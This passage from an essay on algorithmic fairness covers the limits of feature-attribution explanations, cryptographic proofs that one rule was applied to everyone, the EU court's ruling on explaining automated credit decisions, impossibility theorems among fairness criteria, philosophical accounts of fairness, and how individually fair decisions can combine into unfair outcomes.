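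The axioms don't determine the reference applicant, however. If the lender compares this applicant with someone who has debts of £1,000 and has also spent only six months in the job, the difference is 40 points, and the debts account for all of it while time in the job gets a share of zero. Both explanations are correct, and a lender that would rather not discuss job tenure can choose the second. Jessica Hullman's post on a statistics blog, *Explainable AI works, but only when we don't need it* (2023), discusses this kind of problem, which arises when the person giving an explanation and the person receiving it have conflicting interests, as a lender and a rejected borrower often do.

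Attributions also can't show a borrower whether paying off £1,000 would help, whichever reference applicant is chosen. Suppose two tools both give the four scores in the table, but for debts of £8,000 and six months in the job, one gives a score of 40 and the other gives 10. Paying off some debt helps with the first tool and hurts with the second, yet their attributions are identical because the formula uses only those four scores.

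Blair Bilodeau, Natasha Jaques, Pang Wei Koh and Been Kim proved a general result of this kind in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2024). It covers every attribution method that is both complete and linear, including SHAP, for sufficiently flexible types of model, such as neural networks. In the worst case, a user who tries to infer from the attributions how changing one input would affect the output can do no better than guess at random. The theorem doesn't apply to a simple points scorecard, where a negative share does show which way to change that input. Even where the theorem applies, the attributions still correctly divide up the difference from the reference applicant.

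Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what the user wants to know and then testing the model directly. The lender could run the tool again with debts of £8,000 and report the result. This remedy is itself formal, so the theorem counts against one specification of a good explanation but doesn't show that explanations can't be specified.

The law professors Babic and Cohen (2024) raise a more basic objection in *The Algorithmic Explainability “Bait and Switch”*. Many explanation methods fit a simpler model that imitates the original, then explain the imitation. The borrower receives a plausible story that may not include the actual reasons for the refusal. Babic and Cohen argue that such explanations often can't guide people's actions and are a poor basis for a legal requirement. They prefer models that people can understand directly, even though these will sometimes be less accurate.

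### Proving that everyone faced the same rule

Companies often refuse to disclose a rule because it is a trade secret or because applicants might game it. *Accountable Algorithms* (2017), by Joshua Kroll, Joanna Huey, Solon Barocas and colleagues, proposes two cryptographic tools that can prove "procedural regularity" without revealing the rule. Procedural regularity means that an organisation decided every case by the same rule and fixed it before knowing whom the rule would affect.

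A cryptographic commitment lets a lender fix its rule in advance without revealing it. The lender runs the rule and a secret random number through a standard function and publishes the short string that comes out. Nobody can work out the rule from the string, and the lender can't later claim that it committed to a different rule. A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For example, you could prove to a colour-blind friend that two balls differ in colour. Your friend hides the balls, either swaps them or doesn't, then shows them to you again and asks whether they were swapped. The chance of answering correctly 20 times in a row by guessing is about one in a million, so if you do, your friend can be confident that the colours differ, but still doesn't know what colour either ball is.

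For loans, the procedure would go roughly as follows:

1. Before taking applications, the lender publishes a commitment to its rule, f.
2. When someone applies, the lender commits to that person's data, x, and gives the applicant the means to open this second envelope and check the data.
3. The lender announces its decision, y, with a zero-knowledge proof that y = f(x) for the rule and the data in the two envelopes.
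4. Anyone can check the proof. If a dispute reaches court, a judge can order the lender to open the first envelope.

Lotteries need an extra step because the organisation could otherwise run many random draws and keep the one it liked. In 2011 the US State Department had to cancel the results of its visa lottery after a programming error picked most of the winners from people who had applied in the first two days. An agency can prevent manipulation and suspicion by committing to a secret number in advance and combining it with a public random event, such as a televised roll of dice.

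These proofs guarantee only consistency, so a lender that rejected every woman would pass. But the same methods can prove more about a hidden rule. *FairProof* (2024), by Chhavi Yadav, Amrita Roy Chowdhury, Dan Boneh and Kamalika Chaudhuri, presents a way for a model's owner to prove a version of individual fairness without revealing the model's parameters. Each customer receives a certificate that people who differ from them by up to a stated distance would get the same decision. The researchers demonstrated this on small neural networks, and proofs of this kind require much more computation as models grow. Like any guarantee about a model, they don't cover decisions in which a manager overrules it.

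Cryptographic proofs give a rejected borrower strong reason to believe that the lender applied the same rule to everyone, but they don't reveal the rule. That may be enough for someone who suspects favouritism, but it doesn't help someone who wants to qualify for a loan next year.

### Seeing a system without being able to govern it

In *Seeing without Knowing* (2016), media and technology scholars Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford challenged the assumption behind most disclosure rules, which is that seeing inside a system lets people know how it works, and that knowing how it works lets them govern it. They listed ten ways this can fail, four of which matter most for anyone writing a specification.

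Disclosure may put seeing a system ahead of understanding it. People usually come to understand a complicated system by using it, asking questions and watching what happens when something changes, which a document doesn't let them do. An organisation can also disclose so much that the important parts are hard to find. A rule that lists required documents allows this, since 10,000 pages can contain every item on the list. Developers also keep changing their systems, so the code that a company publishes in January may not be the code that ranked an applicant in March.

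Engineers can deal with some of this by improving the specification. A regulator can limit the length of a notice, and a commitment can tie each decision to the exact version of the rule behind it. The remaining limit is harder to fix with better documents, because disclosure changes nothing if its recipients have no power over the organisation, and an organisation that feels no shame has little reason to fear exposure. Ananny and Crawford conclude that people should hold the whole arrangement of humans and software to account by looking across it, not only inside one component. Selbst and colleagues make a similar argument about fairness. Ananny and Crawford's paper lists ways transparency can fail but doesn't measure how often it does.

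danah boyd, who founded the research institute Data & Society and writes her name in lower case, made a similar case to a roundtable at the European Parliament. boyd (2016), in *Transparency ≠ Accountability*, argued that algorithmic transparency "creates false hope". Her main example is Heartbleed, a security flaw that entered the widely used OpenSSL software in 2011. Hundreds of thousands of web servers depended on the code, anyone could read it, and everyone agreed on what it should do. Nobody reported the flaw until 2014. If experts with every incentive to find an error can miss it for that long, a rejected job applicant is unlikely to find one by reading a vendor's code.

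The example is a little weaker than it looks, because outsiders did eventually find the flaw, and being able to read the code helped them. boyd's other example is harder to answer. Facebook's News Feed ranks posts for one person by comparing that person's behaviour with everyone else's, so people can learn little from the algorithm without the data, and releasing the data would violate other users' privacy. Many credit and hiring models have the same problem, since an applicant's score depends on past applicants' outcomes.

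boyd's positive proposal is not hostile to formal definitions. She thinks that accountability fails mainly because societies haven't decided what they want. Programmers who wrote scheduling software for shops, for example, had instructions to maximise efficiency, and the result was erratic shifts that left workers without sleep and harmed their children. She praises computer scientists who altered a hiring tool's training data so that it could not infer race or sex from other inputs. They could do so because American employment law had told them what equal opportunity meant. When people define fairness clearly, she says, programmers can protect it computationally. This puts her near Narayanan, who also wants goals precise enough to program and a public process for choosing them.

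A prisoner with no right of appeal can understand a clear and truthful explanation of a decision and still be unable to do anything about it. If transparency required the standing to act as well as understanding, that explanation would not count as transparent, which seems odd. Aula and Erkkilä (2024) observe in *AI and transparency* that calls for transparency often rest on an assumed link with accountability. Keeping transparency and accountability separate makes it easier to see whether the prisoner needs a better explanation or a right of appeal.

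Disclosure that most decision subjects cannot understand can still help them if journalists, lawyers or researchers can use it. ProPublica's reporters had no standing in any defendant's case, but the scores they obtained let them start a public argument about COMPAS that the defendants could not have started alone.

### Must every decision come with an explanation?

The 2026 collection edited by Nyholm and colleagues includes two chapters on this question, "Are Explanations of AI Decisions Morally Necessary?" by Emily Sullivan and "Doing Without Explainable AI" by David Danks. Both philosophers are sceptics, but according to the editors they doubt different things.

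Sullivan doubts that there should be a duty to explain every decision. She worries that it would create a new moral problem, which she calls "the tyranny of rationalization". A bureaucracy could use software to generate explanations for whatever outcome it preferred. The lender above shows how easily this might happen, since it can remove job tenure from an explanation, without saying anything false, just by changing the reference applicant.

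Danks agrees that explanations are generally ethically good, but thinks that the kind researchers usually mean by "explainable AI" lacks what makes explanations valuable. In the loan example, the borrower might reasonably ask why the lender holds a new job against people. An attribution of −20 shows how much the new job counted against her, but doesn't explain why the lender considers it.

An independent check would ease Sullivan's worry more than Danks's. If an auditor can rerun the tool with different data, it is harder for the lender to invent a convenient account. But even an accurate description of the model would leave out why people chose that objective and those inputs. Danks's argument is therefore compatible with requiring the lender's staff to justify their choices, and is mainly an argument against letting software do this for them.

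Some philosophers think reliability matters more than explanation. Alex John London pointed out in 2019 that doctors prescribed aspirin for decades without knowing how it worked, because they could see that it worked. The comparison works best where someone can check the results. A doctor can observe whether a patient recovers, but a bank never learns whether an applicant it turned away would have repaid. The applicant therefore can't rely on a record of correct refusals.

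Neither chapter argues for a duty to explain, but other philosophers have. One argument is that individuals need to know the rules so that they can plan around them and speak up when a decision-maker gets something wrong. Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, focuses instead on organisations, which increasingly use secret and complex software to gain or strengthen power over people. Such power is in general permissible only if they exercise it legitimately and with proper authority. Lazar argues that reasonably competent members of the community must be able to tell whether this is so, which requires the powerful to explain how they decide.

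Lazar's argument partly avoids the objections from Sullivan and Danks. A community can judge whether a lender's system is legitimate from an account of its purpose, rules and results, without a separate explanation for each refused loan. But such an account may be little help to a person who wants to know why the lender refused her.

### The right to meaningful information in European law

European Union law gives such a person a right to an explanation, and the EU's highest court has ruled on what that explanation must contain. The case began when an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer, known as CK, a €10-a-month contract. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) notes that the operator relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, even though her credit score was good. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's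 main privacy law, entitles people in her position to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

An Austrian court found in a final decision that the company had given CK neither this information nor a sufficient reason for withholding it. She still didn't get a proper explanation, because the Vienna authority responsible for enforcing it thought the company had already done enough. She took the matter to Vienna's administrative court, which asked the Court of Justice of the European Union what the company had to provide. An expert had advised the Vienna court that CK needed at least the personal data used, the mathematical formula and the value the company had assigned her for each factor.

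On 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice held in case C-203/22 that neither a complex mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step satisfies the right by itself, because neither is a sufficiently concise and intelligible explanation. Even if the calculation is complex, the company must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied" so that the customer can understand which of her personal data it used and how. The company does not necessarily have to disclose the whole algorithm, according to a passage quoted in heise online's *ECJ*.

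The court suggested one kind of explanation that might be good enough. According to the CJEU's press release on the judgment, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), it could be appropriate to tell the customer how far "a variation in the personal data taken into account" would have changed the result. Feature attributions can't reliably show this, according to Bilodeau and colleagues. If Dun & Bradstreet had used the invented lending tool, CK would have learned from "debts −30, time in job −20" which data counted against her, but not whether smaller debts would have got her the contract. To find that out, the company would have to rerun the tool with different figures, as Bilodeau and colleagues recommend. The words "actually applied" also seem to rule out explaining a simplified imitation, the practice Babic and Cohen object to, although the court did not discuss particular methods.

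The court rejected both full disclosure of trade secrets and a general exemption for them. A company that thinks an explanation would reveal a secret must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the customer may see. National law can't rule out access in advance for every case involving a trade secret. This resembles the fourth step of the cryptographic procedure, in which a judge can open the envelope but the public can't. Without a prior commitment, a judge could find it difficult to tell whether the formula the company produced was the one it had used on CK.

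The judgment is much closer to the relational account than to a list of required documents. The court tied the right to its purpose, which is to let people understand an automated decision and use their separate GDPR right to challenge it. But the company's duty concerns what it communicates, and the court did not require proof that CK had understood. A data protection authority could still question a sample of rejected customers, but the judgment does not oblige it to.

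## Whether any definition can settle what is fair

A customer could fully understand a lender's reasons for refusing a loan and still think the rule was unfair. To settle their dispute with a formal definition, someone would have to show that a rule can capture fairness, and that either the plausible fairness criteria don't conflict or one of them is right.

### Can the criteria hold together?

ProPublica criticized COMPAS for unequal error rates, and Northpointe replied that the tool came close to predictive parity. Chouldechova (2017) used a short equation to explain why the tool could not have satisfied both criteria in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*. In the hiring example, let N be the number of applicants in a group, p the group's base rate and FPR its false positive rate. TPR, the true positive rate, is one minus the false negative rate. PPV, the positive predictive value,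 is the share of selected people who are qualified.

The tool selects p × TPR × N qualified people and (1 − p) × FPR × N unqualified people. The ratio of unqualified to qualified people among those selected must also equal (1 − PPV) / PPV. For example, a PPV of 80% means one unqualified person for every four qualified ones. Therefore

[(1 − p) × FPR] / [p × TPR] = (1 − PPV) / PPV,

which rearranges to

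FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × TPR.

Equal error rates require the same false positive rate and true positive rate in both groups, and predictive parity requires the same positive predictive value. If both criteria hold and the tool makes some false positives, p / (1 − p) must also be the same in both groups, where p is the base rate, so the base rates must be equal.

The tool has equal error rates for groups A and B, but its PPV is 80% for A and only 50% for B. Suppose the vendor wants to raise B's PPV to 80% while still selecting 80% of qualified people. Because B's base rate is 20%, its false positive rate would have to fall to 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.05. The tool could then select only 40 of B's 800 unqualified applicants, down from 160, but would still select 100 of A's 500. An unqualified applicant would therefore have a 20% chance of selection in group A and a 5% chance in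 group B. The vendor could instead lower A's PPV to 50%, but the tool would then have to select 80% of A's unqualified applicants.

The equation also explains much of the disparity in COMPAS. In ProPublica's data, the base rate p was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants, so p / (1 − p) was 1.04 and 0.64, respectively. Even with identical PPVs and TPRs, the false positive rate would have been about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. The actual ratio was about 1.9, mainly because the tool also correctly flagged a larger share of the Black defendants who reoffended.

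Chouldechova then considered a simple policy that gives defendants labeled high-risk a longer penalty. If the label always adds ten months, false positive rates of 45% for Black defendants and 23% for white defendants mean that, among those who would not have reoffended, Black defendants serve 2.2 months more on average. She calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one", and her equation doesn't show whether this difference is acceptable.

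Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for tools that give each person a probability. They required calibration within each group, meaning that ten people with a score of 0.3 include three qualified people on average. They also required qualified people to have the same average score in both groups, and likewise for unqualified people. Calibration implies that the scores in a group add up to the number of qualified people in it. If x is the average score of an unqualified person and y is the average score of a qualified person, then

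group A: 500x + 500y = 500

group B: 800x + 200y = 200.

The only solution is x = 0 and y = 1, which means the tool predicts perfectly. If the base rates were equal, both equations would describe the same line and many imperfect scores would satisfy them, including a useless one that gave everyone the base rate. Kleinberg and colleagues showed that equal base rates and perfect prediction are the only exceptions. The proof doesn't depend on how anyone produces the scores, so it also applies to a judge who estimates risk by intuition.

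Demographic parity conflicts with the other criteria too. A group's selection rate is p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR. If groups A and B have equal error rates, their selection rates match only if 0.5 TPR + 0.5 FPR = 0.2 TPR + 0.8 FPR, which requires TPR = FPR and makes the tool no better than a lottery. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026) proves more generally that when base rates differ, a useful but imperfect score can satisfy at most one of demographic parity, equal error rates and calibration.

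### Is near enough good enough?

An organisation may accept figures that are nearly equal, but this helps only to a limited extent. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that as the permitted gaps shrink towards zero, the situation must approach either perfect prediction or equal base rates. *On Fairness and Calibration* (Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues, 2017) likewise found that the conflict weakens smoothly as the constraints loosen.

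Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, counted the mathematically possible combinations of false positive rates, false negative rates and PPVs for two groups. When they allowed each measure to differ between the groups by up to five percentage points, they found many combinations if the base rates were less than 20 points apart. The base rates in the COMPAS data were 12 points apart.

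Groups A and B are 30 points apart, so their tool would have to be very accurate. Suppose it still selects 80% of qualified people in each group, but only 5% of unqualified people in A and 2% in B. The PPVs are then 94% and 91%, and every gap is below five points. But an unqualified person in A is still two and a half times as likely to be selected as one in B, so someone who cares about ratios might not accept this as equal treatment. If A's false positive rate stayed at the original 20%, B's would have to be about 7%, or 13 points lower, for B to reach a PPV of even 75%.

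Bell and colleagues also searched five real data sets for lists of people that came close enough to satisfying all three criteria. In a Ukrainian mathematics exam, where the base rates for male and female students were nearly identical, they found suitable lists of every length they tried. In a German exam, where the base rates were 27% for rural students and 9% for urban students, no list worked. A much smaller gap could also prevent them from finding a suitable list when the outcome was rare. They found none for the Ukrainian-language exam, where the base rates were 4% for female students and 11% for male students.

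These searches used the true outcomes, which a real tool doesn't know when it makes its predictions. So they show that a suitable list exists, but not that a developer could build a model to find it. They are still good evidence against the common assumption that any difference in base rates makes a large conflict unavoidable.

Changing the requirement can also remove the conflict. *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms* (Nielsen and Stewart, 2024) proposes a weaker condition than calibration, called Spanning, which can hold together with equal error rates outside trivial cases. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) identifies conditions under which the impossibility result fails for tools that predict a quantity rather than a yes-or-no outcome. But someone who thinks fairness requires calibration has no reason to accept Spanning just because it is easier to satisfy.

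Adding more criteria doesn't guarantee fairness either, according to Smola and Smola. Many criteria compare the average of some quantity across two groups. Suppose half of one group scores 0.4 and half scores 0.6, while half of another group scores 0.2 and half scores 0.8. The averages are equal, but nobody in the first group scores above 0.7, while half of the second group does. Smola and Smola prove that whenever the groups' data differ, a system can pass every test on a finite checklist and still fail some further test. This can happen even when base rates are equal, although well-chosen additions to the checklist reduce the worst remaining difference.

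Their result would be a serious problem for formal definitions if every statistical difference between groups were unfair, but it is far from obvious that every difference is. Someone who wants to certify fairness needs to know which differences matter.

### Is one criterion the right one?

The philosopher Brian Hedden's *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021) describes a case in which two groups differ but the predictions seem perfectly fair. Forty people each receive a random coin labeled with its true chance of landing heads. They then split at random into two rooms of 20. An algorithm reads each label, reports that number as the person's score, and predicts heads if it is above 0.5. Suppose the coins land heads exactly as often as expected from their labels.

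| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 labelled 0.75, 8 labelled 0.125 | 10 labelled 0.6, 10 labelled 0.4 |
| People whose coins land heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| People with a prediction of heads | 12 of 20 (60%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| False positive rate | 3 of 10 (30%) | 4 of 10 (40%) |
| False negative rate | 1 of 10 (10%) | 4 of 10 (40%) |
| Predictions of heads that are right | 9 of 12 (75%) | 6 of 10 (60%) |

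The algorithm ignores the rooms and uses the best possible evidence. It makes more mistakes in room B only because the coins there are harder to predict. Yet it violates demographic parity, equal error rates and predictive parity, even with equal base rates. Of the 11 criteria Hedden considers, the algorithm satisfies only calibration, so he concludes that the other ten can't be necessary for fairness. This doesn't favour either side in the COMPAS dispute, since Northpointe's preferred measure, predictive parity, is one of the ten. Long (2020) also rejects one of the measures ProPublica used, in *Against false positive rate equality as a measure of fairness*.

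Hedden accepts the objection that race affects people's lives in ways that a randomly assigned room does not, but replies that one fair case violating a criterion is enough to show that the criterion isn't always necessary for fairness. He adds that we could replace the coins with predictions about loans or crime and still assign people randomly to rooms, provided that each score gave the person's true probability.

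*People are not coins* (2022) challenges Hedden on that proviso. A coin's label describes that coin, whereas a lender usually predicts what one person will do from other people's records. The paper argues that the two kinds of prediction differ morally, so criteria that are unnecessary for coins may still be necessary for loans. I think this limits Hedden's conclusion without refuting it, because anyone defending equal error rates for loans still has to explain why using other people's records makes equal rates necessary.

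Supporters of calibration often say that it makes a score mean the same thing for everyone, but *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2024) points out that each person belongs to many groups. Suppose 100 women and 100 men have a score of 0.5, and half of each group are qualified. The score is calibrated by sex. But if 40 of the 50 older women are qualified and only 10 of the 50 younger women are, an older woman with that score has an 80% chance of being qualified and a younger woman has a 20% chance. Calibrating by both age and sex would fix this example, but the same problem could arise with another characteristic.

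Hedden himself describes a case where calibration has an awkward result. If the coins have no labels, but everyone in room A has a coin with a 10% chance of heads and everyone in room B has one with a 30% chance, a calibrated algorithm must base its predictions on people's rooms. He would accept this rather than give up calibration, though he doesn't claim to have proved that calibration is necessary. *Is calibration a fairness requirement?* (2022), which equates fairness with non-discrimination, argues that violating calibration is unfair only in some cases.

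### Belief, action and the cost of mistakes

In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, the law professor Deborah Hellman (2020) argues that the two sides in the COMPAS dispute used measures that serve different purposes. Predictive parity helps us decide what to believe about a person with a high score, but fairness usually concerns what we do to that person, which also depends on how harmful a mistake would be. In her example, someone finds a bat in a baby's house. The doctor thinks the baby almost certainly doesn't have rabies, but recommends shots anyway because the disease is fatal without treatment.

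Hellman illustrates the difference with an invented medical test for two groups, the Greens and the Blues. Of 100 Greens, 66 are sick, and 60 of them test positive, as do 20 of the 34 healthy Greens. Of 100 Blues, 38 are sick, and 16 of them test positive, as do 5 of the 62 healthy Blues. A positive result is correct about three-quarters of the time in each group. But 59% of healthy Greens test positive, compared with 8% of healthy Blues. The test also misses 9% of sick Greens and 58% of sick Blues. If a parole board used a tool with these error rates, it would often keep harmless Greens in prison and would release many dangerous Blues.

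She therefore focuses on the ratio of false positives to false negatives. Criminal courts demand strong evidence because they consider it much worse to convict an innocent person than to acquit a guilty one. If a tool's errors are mostly false positives for one group and mostly false negatives for another, we have reason to ask whether it has in effect given the second group more benefit of the doubt.

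Hellman treats an unequal ratio as a reason to suspect a problem, such as biased data or a tool that compounds an earlier injustice, but not as unfair in itself. This makes her position more compatible with Hedden's than it first appears. The predictions in his example are fair even though the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate is 3 in room A and 1 in room B, and he agrees that violating a criterion can be evidence of unfairness. They disagree more about calibration. Hedden finds it plausible as a requirement of fair prediction, while Hellman thinks a test that is less accurate for one group isn't necessarily unfair to that group, depending on whether the mistakes help or harm its members.

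Her argument works best when we know how a prediction will affect people. A school that wrongly expects a pupil to fail might offer extra tutoring, and this false positive could help the pupil, so no single error criterion can be right in every setting.

### Changing the problem instead

Ben Green, a scholar of algorithms and public policy, argues that the conflict between criteria comes from studying one decision in isolation. The theorems take the groups' base rates as given, and the choice between criteria matters so much because the decision has serious consequences. Green draws on theories of substantive equality, which consider people's actual opportunities as well as how a procedure treats them. He would first ask whether reformers could reduce the inequalities behind the base rates, or change the decision so that they do less damage. If a county offered high-risk defendants transport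 to court and help with housing instead of jailing them, a false positive would be far less harmful.

This shows that choosing a criterion may be a poor use of reformers' effort, though the equation still applies to defendants who come before a judge tomorrow. Hedden makes a similar point using congestion charges. If a charge hurts poorer drivers, a city could keep it and cut their taxes rather than redesign it to solve both traffic and poverty. He concedes that the better remedy may be politically impossible or beyond the powers of the tool's designers.

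*Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (Penn and Patty, 2026) studies a case in which an institution can change the base rates by changing people's incentives. Suppose a government tries to pay £50 to everyone who completes a training course. Its tool correctly pays 80% of those who complete the course and mistakenly pays 20% of those who don't. Completing the course thus raises a person's chance of being paid by 60 percentage points, which is worth £30 on average. If the cost of completing the course is spread evenly between £0 and £100 in group A, and between £0 and £200 in group B, 30% of group A will complete it but only 15% of group B.

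The government could raise the reward for group B to £100. Completing the course would then be worth £60 on average, and 30% of group B would do so. The base rates and error rates would now be equal, so the PPVs would be equal too, at 63%. But the government would be paying people in B twice as much as people in A for the same decision by the tool. Penn and Patty show that this kind of unequal treatment is not always necessary, and they don't recommend it as a general remedy. Their model also applies only if people understand the incentives and can respond to them, which is less plausible for a defendant whose risk score depends on an old conviction.

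### Can any rule be enough?

Even a criterion that everyone accepted might lead to an unfair decision in an unusual case. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle described equity as a correction of the law where its generality makes it go wrong. A lawmaker has to write for the usual case, and a good judge decides the unusual one as the lawmaker would have if present. Aristotle compared this way of judging to the soft lead ruler that builders on Lesbos bent to fit a stone.

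Suppose a lender refuses anyone who has missed three payments in the past year. One applicant missed hers while unconscious in hospital. The lender could add an exception for hospital stays, but the next applicant may have missed payments because of an error in his bank's software. Aristotle thought such gaps in rules came from the variety of human affairs, so they weren't necessarily the lawmaker's fault.

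In the *Rhetoric*, Aristotle also advised lawmakers to settle as much as they could in advance, partly because judges face particular people and may let friendship, hatred or self-interest affect their decisions. His view supports a general rule with a right of appeal. An auditor could still check whether the lender grants exceptions to men and women at similar rates, even if nobody could list every good reason for an exception.

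In his 1979 essay *Virtue and Reason*, John McDowell made the more radical argument that however carefully we wrote down what virtue requires, cases would arise in which following the rules mechanically seemed wrong. He supported this with Ludwig Wittgenstein's example of a pupil who learns to add two, but after 1,000 writes 1,004 and 1,008 and insists that he is continuing in the same way. Another formula might not help, since he could misunderstand that too. We rely on a shared sense of which steps count as the same. Individual fairness, which requires a lender to treat similar people similarly, depends on this kind of judgement whenever someone chooses the measure of similarity.

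The moral particularist Jonathan Dancy argues that the same fact can count for an action in one case and against it, or not at all, in another. Borrowing a book from you normally gives me a reason to return it to you, but it may not if I discover that you stole the book from the library. Equal error rates may likewise count in favour of a tool if the vendor achieved them by finding more qualified people in a neglected group, but not if it achieved them by randomly rejecting qualified people in the other group.

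Defenders of principles reply that Dancy's examples may only show that the right principle is a more complicated one, such as "return what you borrow to its rightful owner". Dancy doubts that such additions will ever be complete. But a court or employer needs only a rule that does better in a limited range of cases than officials would do without one, not a complete theory of morality. Neither McDowell nor Dancy shows that such a rule is impossible.

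### Disagreement over the word

In 1956, the philosopher W. B. Gallie introduced the phrase "essentially contested concepts" for ideas such as democracy, art and social justice. He imagined a championship in which supporters judged teams by their style of play rather than their wins. Each team's supporters could give good reasons for calling their team the true champions, and no argument would settle the matter. Gallie thought such a dispute could still be rational and raise the standard of play. If fairness is such a concept, a formal definition adds another position to the dispute without settling it.

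Even if no definition can settle what is fair, some answers may still be better than others, and institutions can choose one for practical purposes. People may never agree about when someone is mature enough to vote, but a legislature can set the voting age at 18 and an official can check a birth certificate.

Some disagreements are less deep because people use the word "fairness" for different things. *This Thing Called Fairness* (Mulligan, Kroll and colleagues, 2019) describes how its meaning varies between disciplines. A lawyer may be concerned with whether people had a hearing and a chance to correct the evidence. A computer scientist may compare error rates, while a mathematician who studies how to divide a cake may ask whether anyone would prefer another person's slice. Social scientists may object to treating race as a simple attribute of a person.

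A tool could meet the computer scientist's definition of fairness without giving the lawyer's client a hearing. Mulligan and colleagues therefore list questions for researchers to discuss before they build anything, including whom fairness should protect and what would violate it. They see the statistical criteria as "operationalizations of criteria it may be unreasonable to violate", rather than full specifications of fairness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly includes complaints that involve no comparison between people, regardless of whether they are called matters of fairness or of justice.

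### Broome and Rawls on general definitions

Some philosophers have offered general definitions of fairness all the same. John Broome, in his 1990 paper *Fairness*, began with the idea of a claim, which is a duty owed to a particular person that they should have some good. There may be other reasons to give someone the good, such as the benefit to everyone else, but these aren't claims. Fairness requires an institution to satisfy people's claims in proportion to their strength. If c₁ and c₂ are the strengths of two people's claims, and s₁ and s₂ are the amounts they receive, then

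s₁ / c₁ = s₂ / c₂.

For example, if a bankrupt company has £600 left and owes three people £600, £400 and £200, it should pay them £300, £200 and £100. When people have equal claims to something indivisible, such as a kidney, Broome thinks a lottery can provide some fairness by giving each an equal chance. He doesn't think fairness always outweighs other considerations, since giving nobody a kidney would satisfy equal claims equally but would be a terrible policy.

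This precise definition shows that a general theory of fairness can take a mathematical form. To apply it to hiring, we must also judge who has a claim. If every qualified applicant has an equal claim to the job, each should have the same chance, which implies equal false negative rates. If applicants have claims only on the basis of the evidence available to the employer, those with the same evidence should have the same chance, even if this leads to unequal error rates. On this second view, Hedden's coin algorithm would treat everyone fairly. Broome's formula therefore replaces the dispute about criteria with one about claims, which may be easier to discuss but which the formula can't settle.

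In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls used the term "pure procedural justice" for cases in which we can define a fair result entirely by the procedure that produces it. If gamblers freely make a series of fair bets and nobody cheats, the final distribution of money is fair, whatever it is. There is no separate standard for who should end up with the money. The players must actually have played a fair game, and it isn't enough that a fair game could have produced the same result.

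A school that allocates its last places by lottery may fit this description. An inspector could check that every eligible child had one ticket and that the draw was random, without asking whether the winners deserved their places. The rules of the lottery would completely specify fairness for that decision, provided that the eligibility rules were fair too.

Hiring and bail are more like Rawls's example of a criminal trial, which he called imperfect procedural justice. A trial has an independent standard, that courts should convict all and only the guilty, but no procedure guarantees this. A risk tool is also meant to achieve a result outside the procedure, so even if everyone follows the rules, we can still ask who bears the burden of its mistakes. Rawls's theory helps with lotteries, but a court must still choose among the criteria.

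### The theorems require a choice

We can work out the conflict in groups A and B from a few numbers about one tool, without knowing anything about the company that uses it. An emergent property would depend on how the tool and the company interact, so the impossibility theorems are not evidence that fairness is emergent.

The conflict also remains when we look at the whole system. If we replace the tool's recommendations with the manager's final job offers, the same equation connects the new false positive rate, true positive rate and PPV. A company that audits its whole hiring process still can't equalise all three when the base rates differ and its decisions are imperfect. It has more ways to respond than a software vendor, since it can train applicants or change what happens after a rejection, but until those changes work it has to decide which inequality to accept.

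Mulligan and colleagues note that researchers have proved similar impossibility results about voting. No voting system satisfies every condition that seems reasonable, yet countries still choose one, write down its rules and check whether officials follow them. A legislature could likewise require equal false positive rates for pretrial detention, where a mistake can put a harmless person in jail. It could require calibration for a medical risk score that helps patients decide whether to have surgery. It could state both rules exactly, but it would have to defend these choices by arguing about liberty, health and the harm that errors cause.

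## Whether fair components make a fair system

A fairness criterion can hold for each part of a system and still fail for the whole. A legislature can require every tool to meet the criterion it has chosen, but most people face several tools and officials who may or may not follow them.

Suppose two employers each use a tool that makes offers to half of group X and half of group Y, so both tools satisfy demographic parity. In group X, the tools select the same people. In group Y, each tool selects the people the other rejects. So 50% of group X get at least one offer, compared with 100% of group Y.

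Demographic parity controls how many people each tool selects, but not how much the two selections overlap. For each group,

P(at least one offer) = P(offer from employer 1) + P(offer from employer 2) − P(both offers).

The first two terms are 50% in both groups, but the last is 50% for X and 0% for Y. An auditor with only one employer's records can't calculate the last term.

Which group is better off depends on what the tools select people for. Someone who needs one job has a better chance in group Y, although half of group X get two offers and can use one to bargain over the other. If the tools selected people for fraud investigations instead, everyone in group Y would face an investigation.

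### How fair decisions combine

*Fairness Under Composition* (Dwork and Ilvento, 2018) began the formal study of this problem. It deals mainly with individual fairness, which limits how much similar people's chances may differ. Dwork had helped define that criterion, so the work comes from within the formal tradition.

One of their cases is college admissions, where a student may care most about getting into at least one college. Suppose two students differ by 0.1 on the agreed measure of similarity, and every college gives the stronger student a 20% chance of admission and the weaker student 10%. Each college is fair by this criterion. If the colleges decide independently, the students' chances of at least one acceptance are as follows.

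| Colleges each student applies to | Stronger student | Weaker student | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 10% | 10 points |
| 2 | 36% | 19% | 17 points |
| 5 | 67% | 41% | 26 points |
| 10 | 89% | 65% | 24 points |
| 30 | 99.9% | 96% | 4 points |

The permitted gap is 10 points, so the admissions system is unfair to a student who applies to five or ten colleges, as many do. It becomes fair again only when nearly everyone gets in somewhere. Dwork and Ilvento also found that adding another fair college keeps the system fair if the existing colleges are fair in combination and already give every student at least an even chance of getting into one of them, and the new college also gives everyone at least an even chance.

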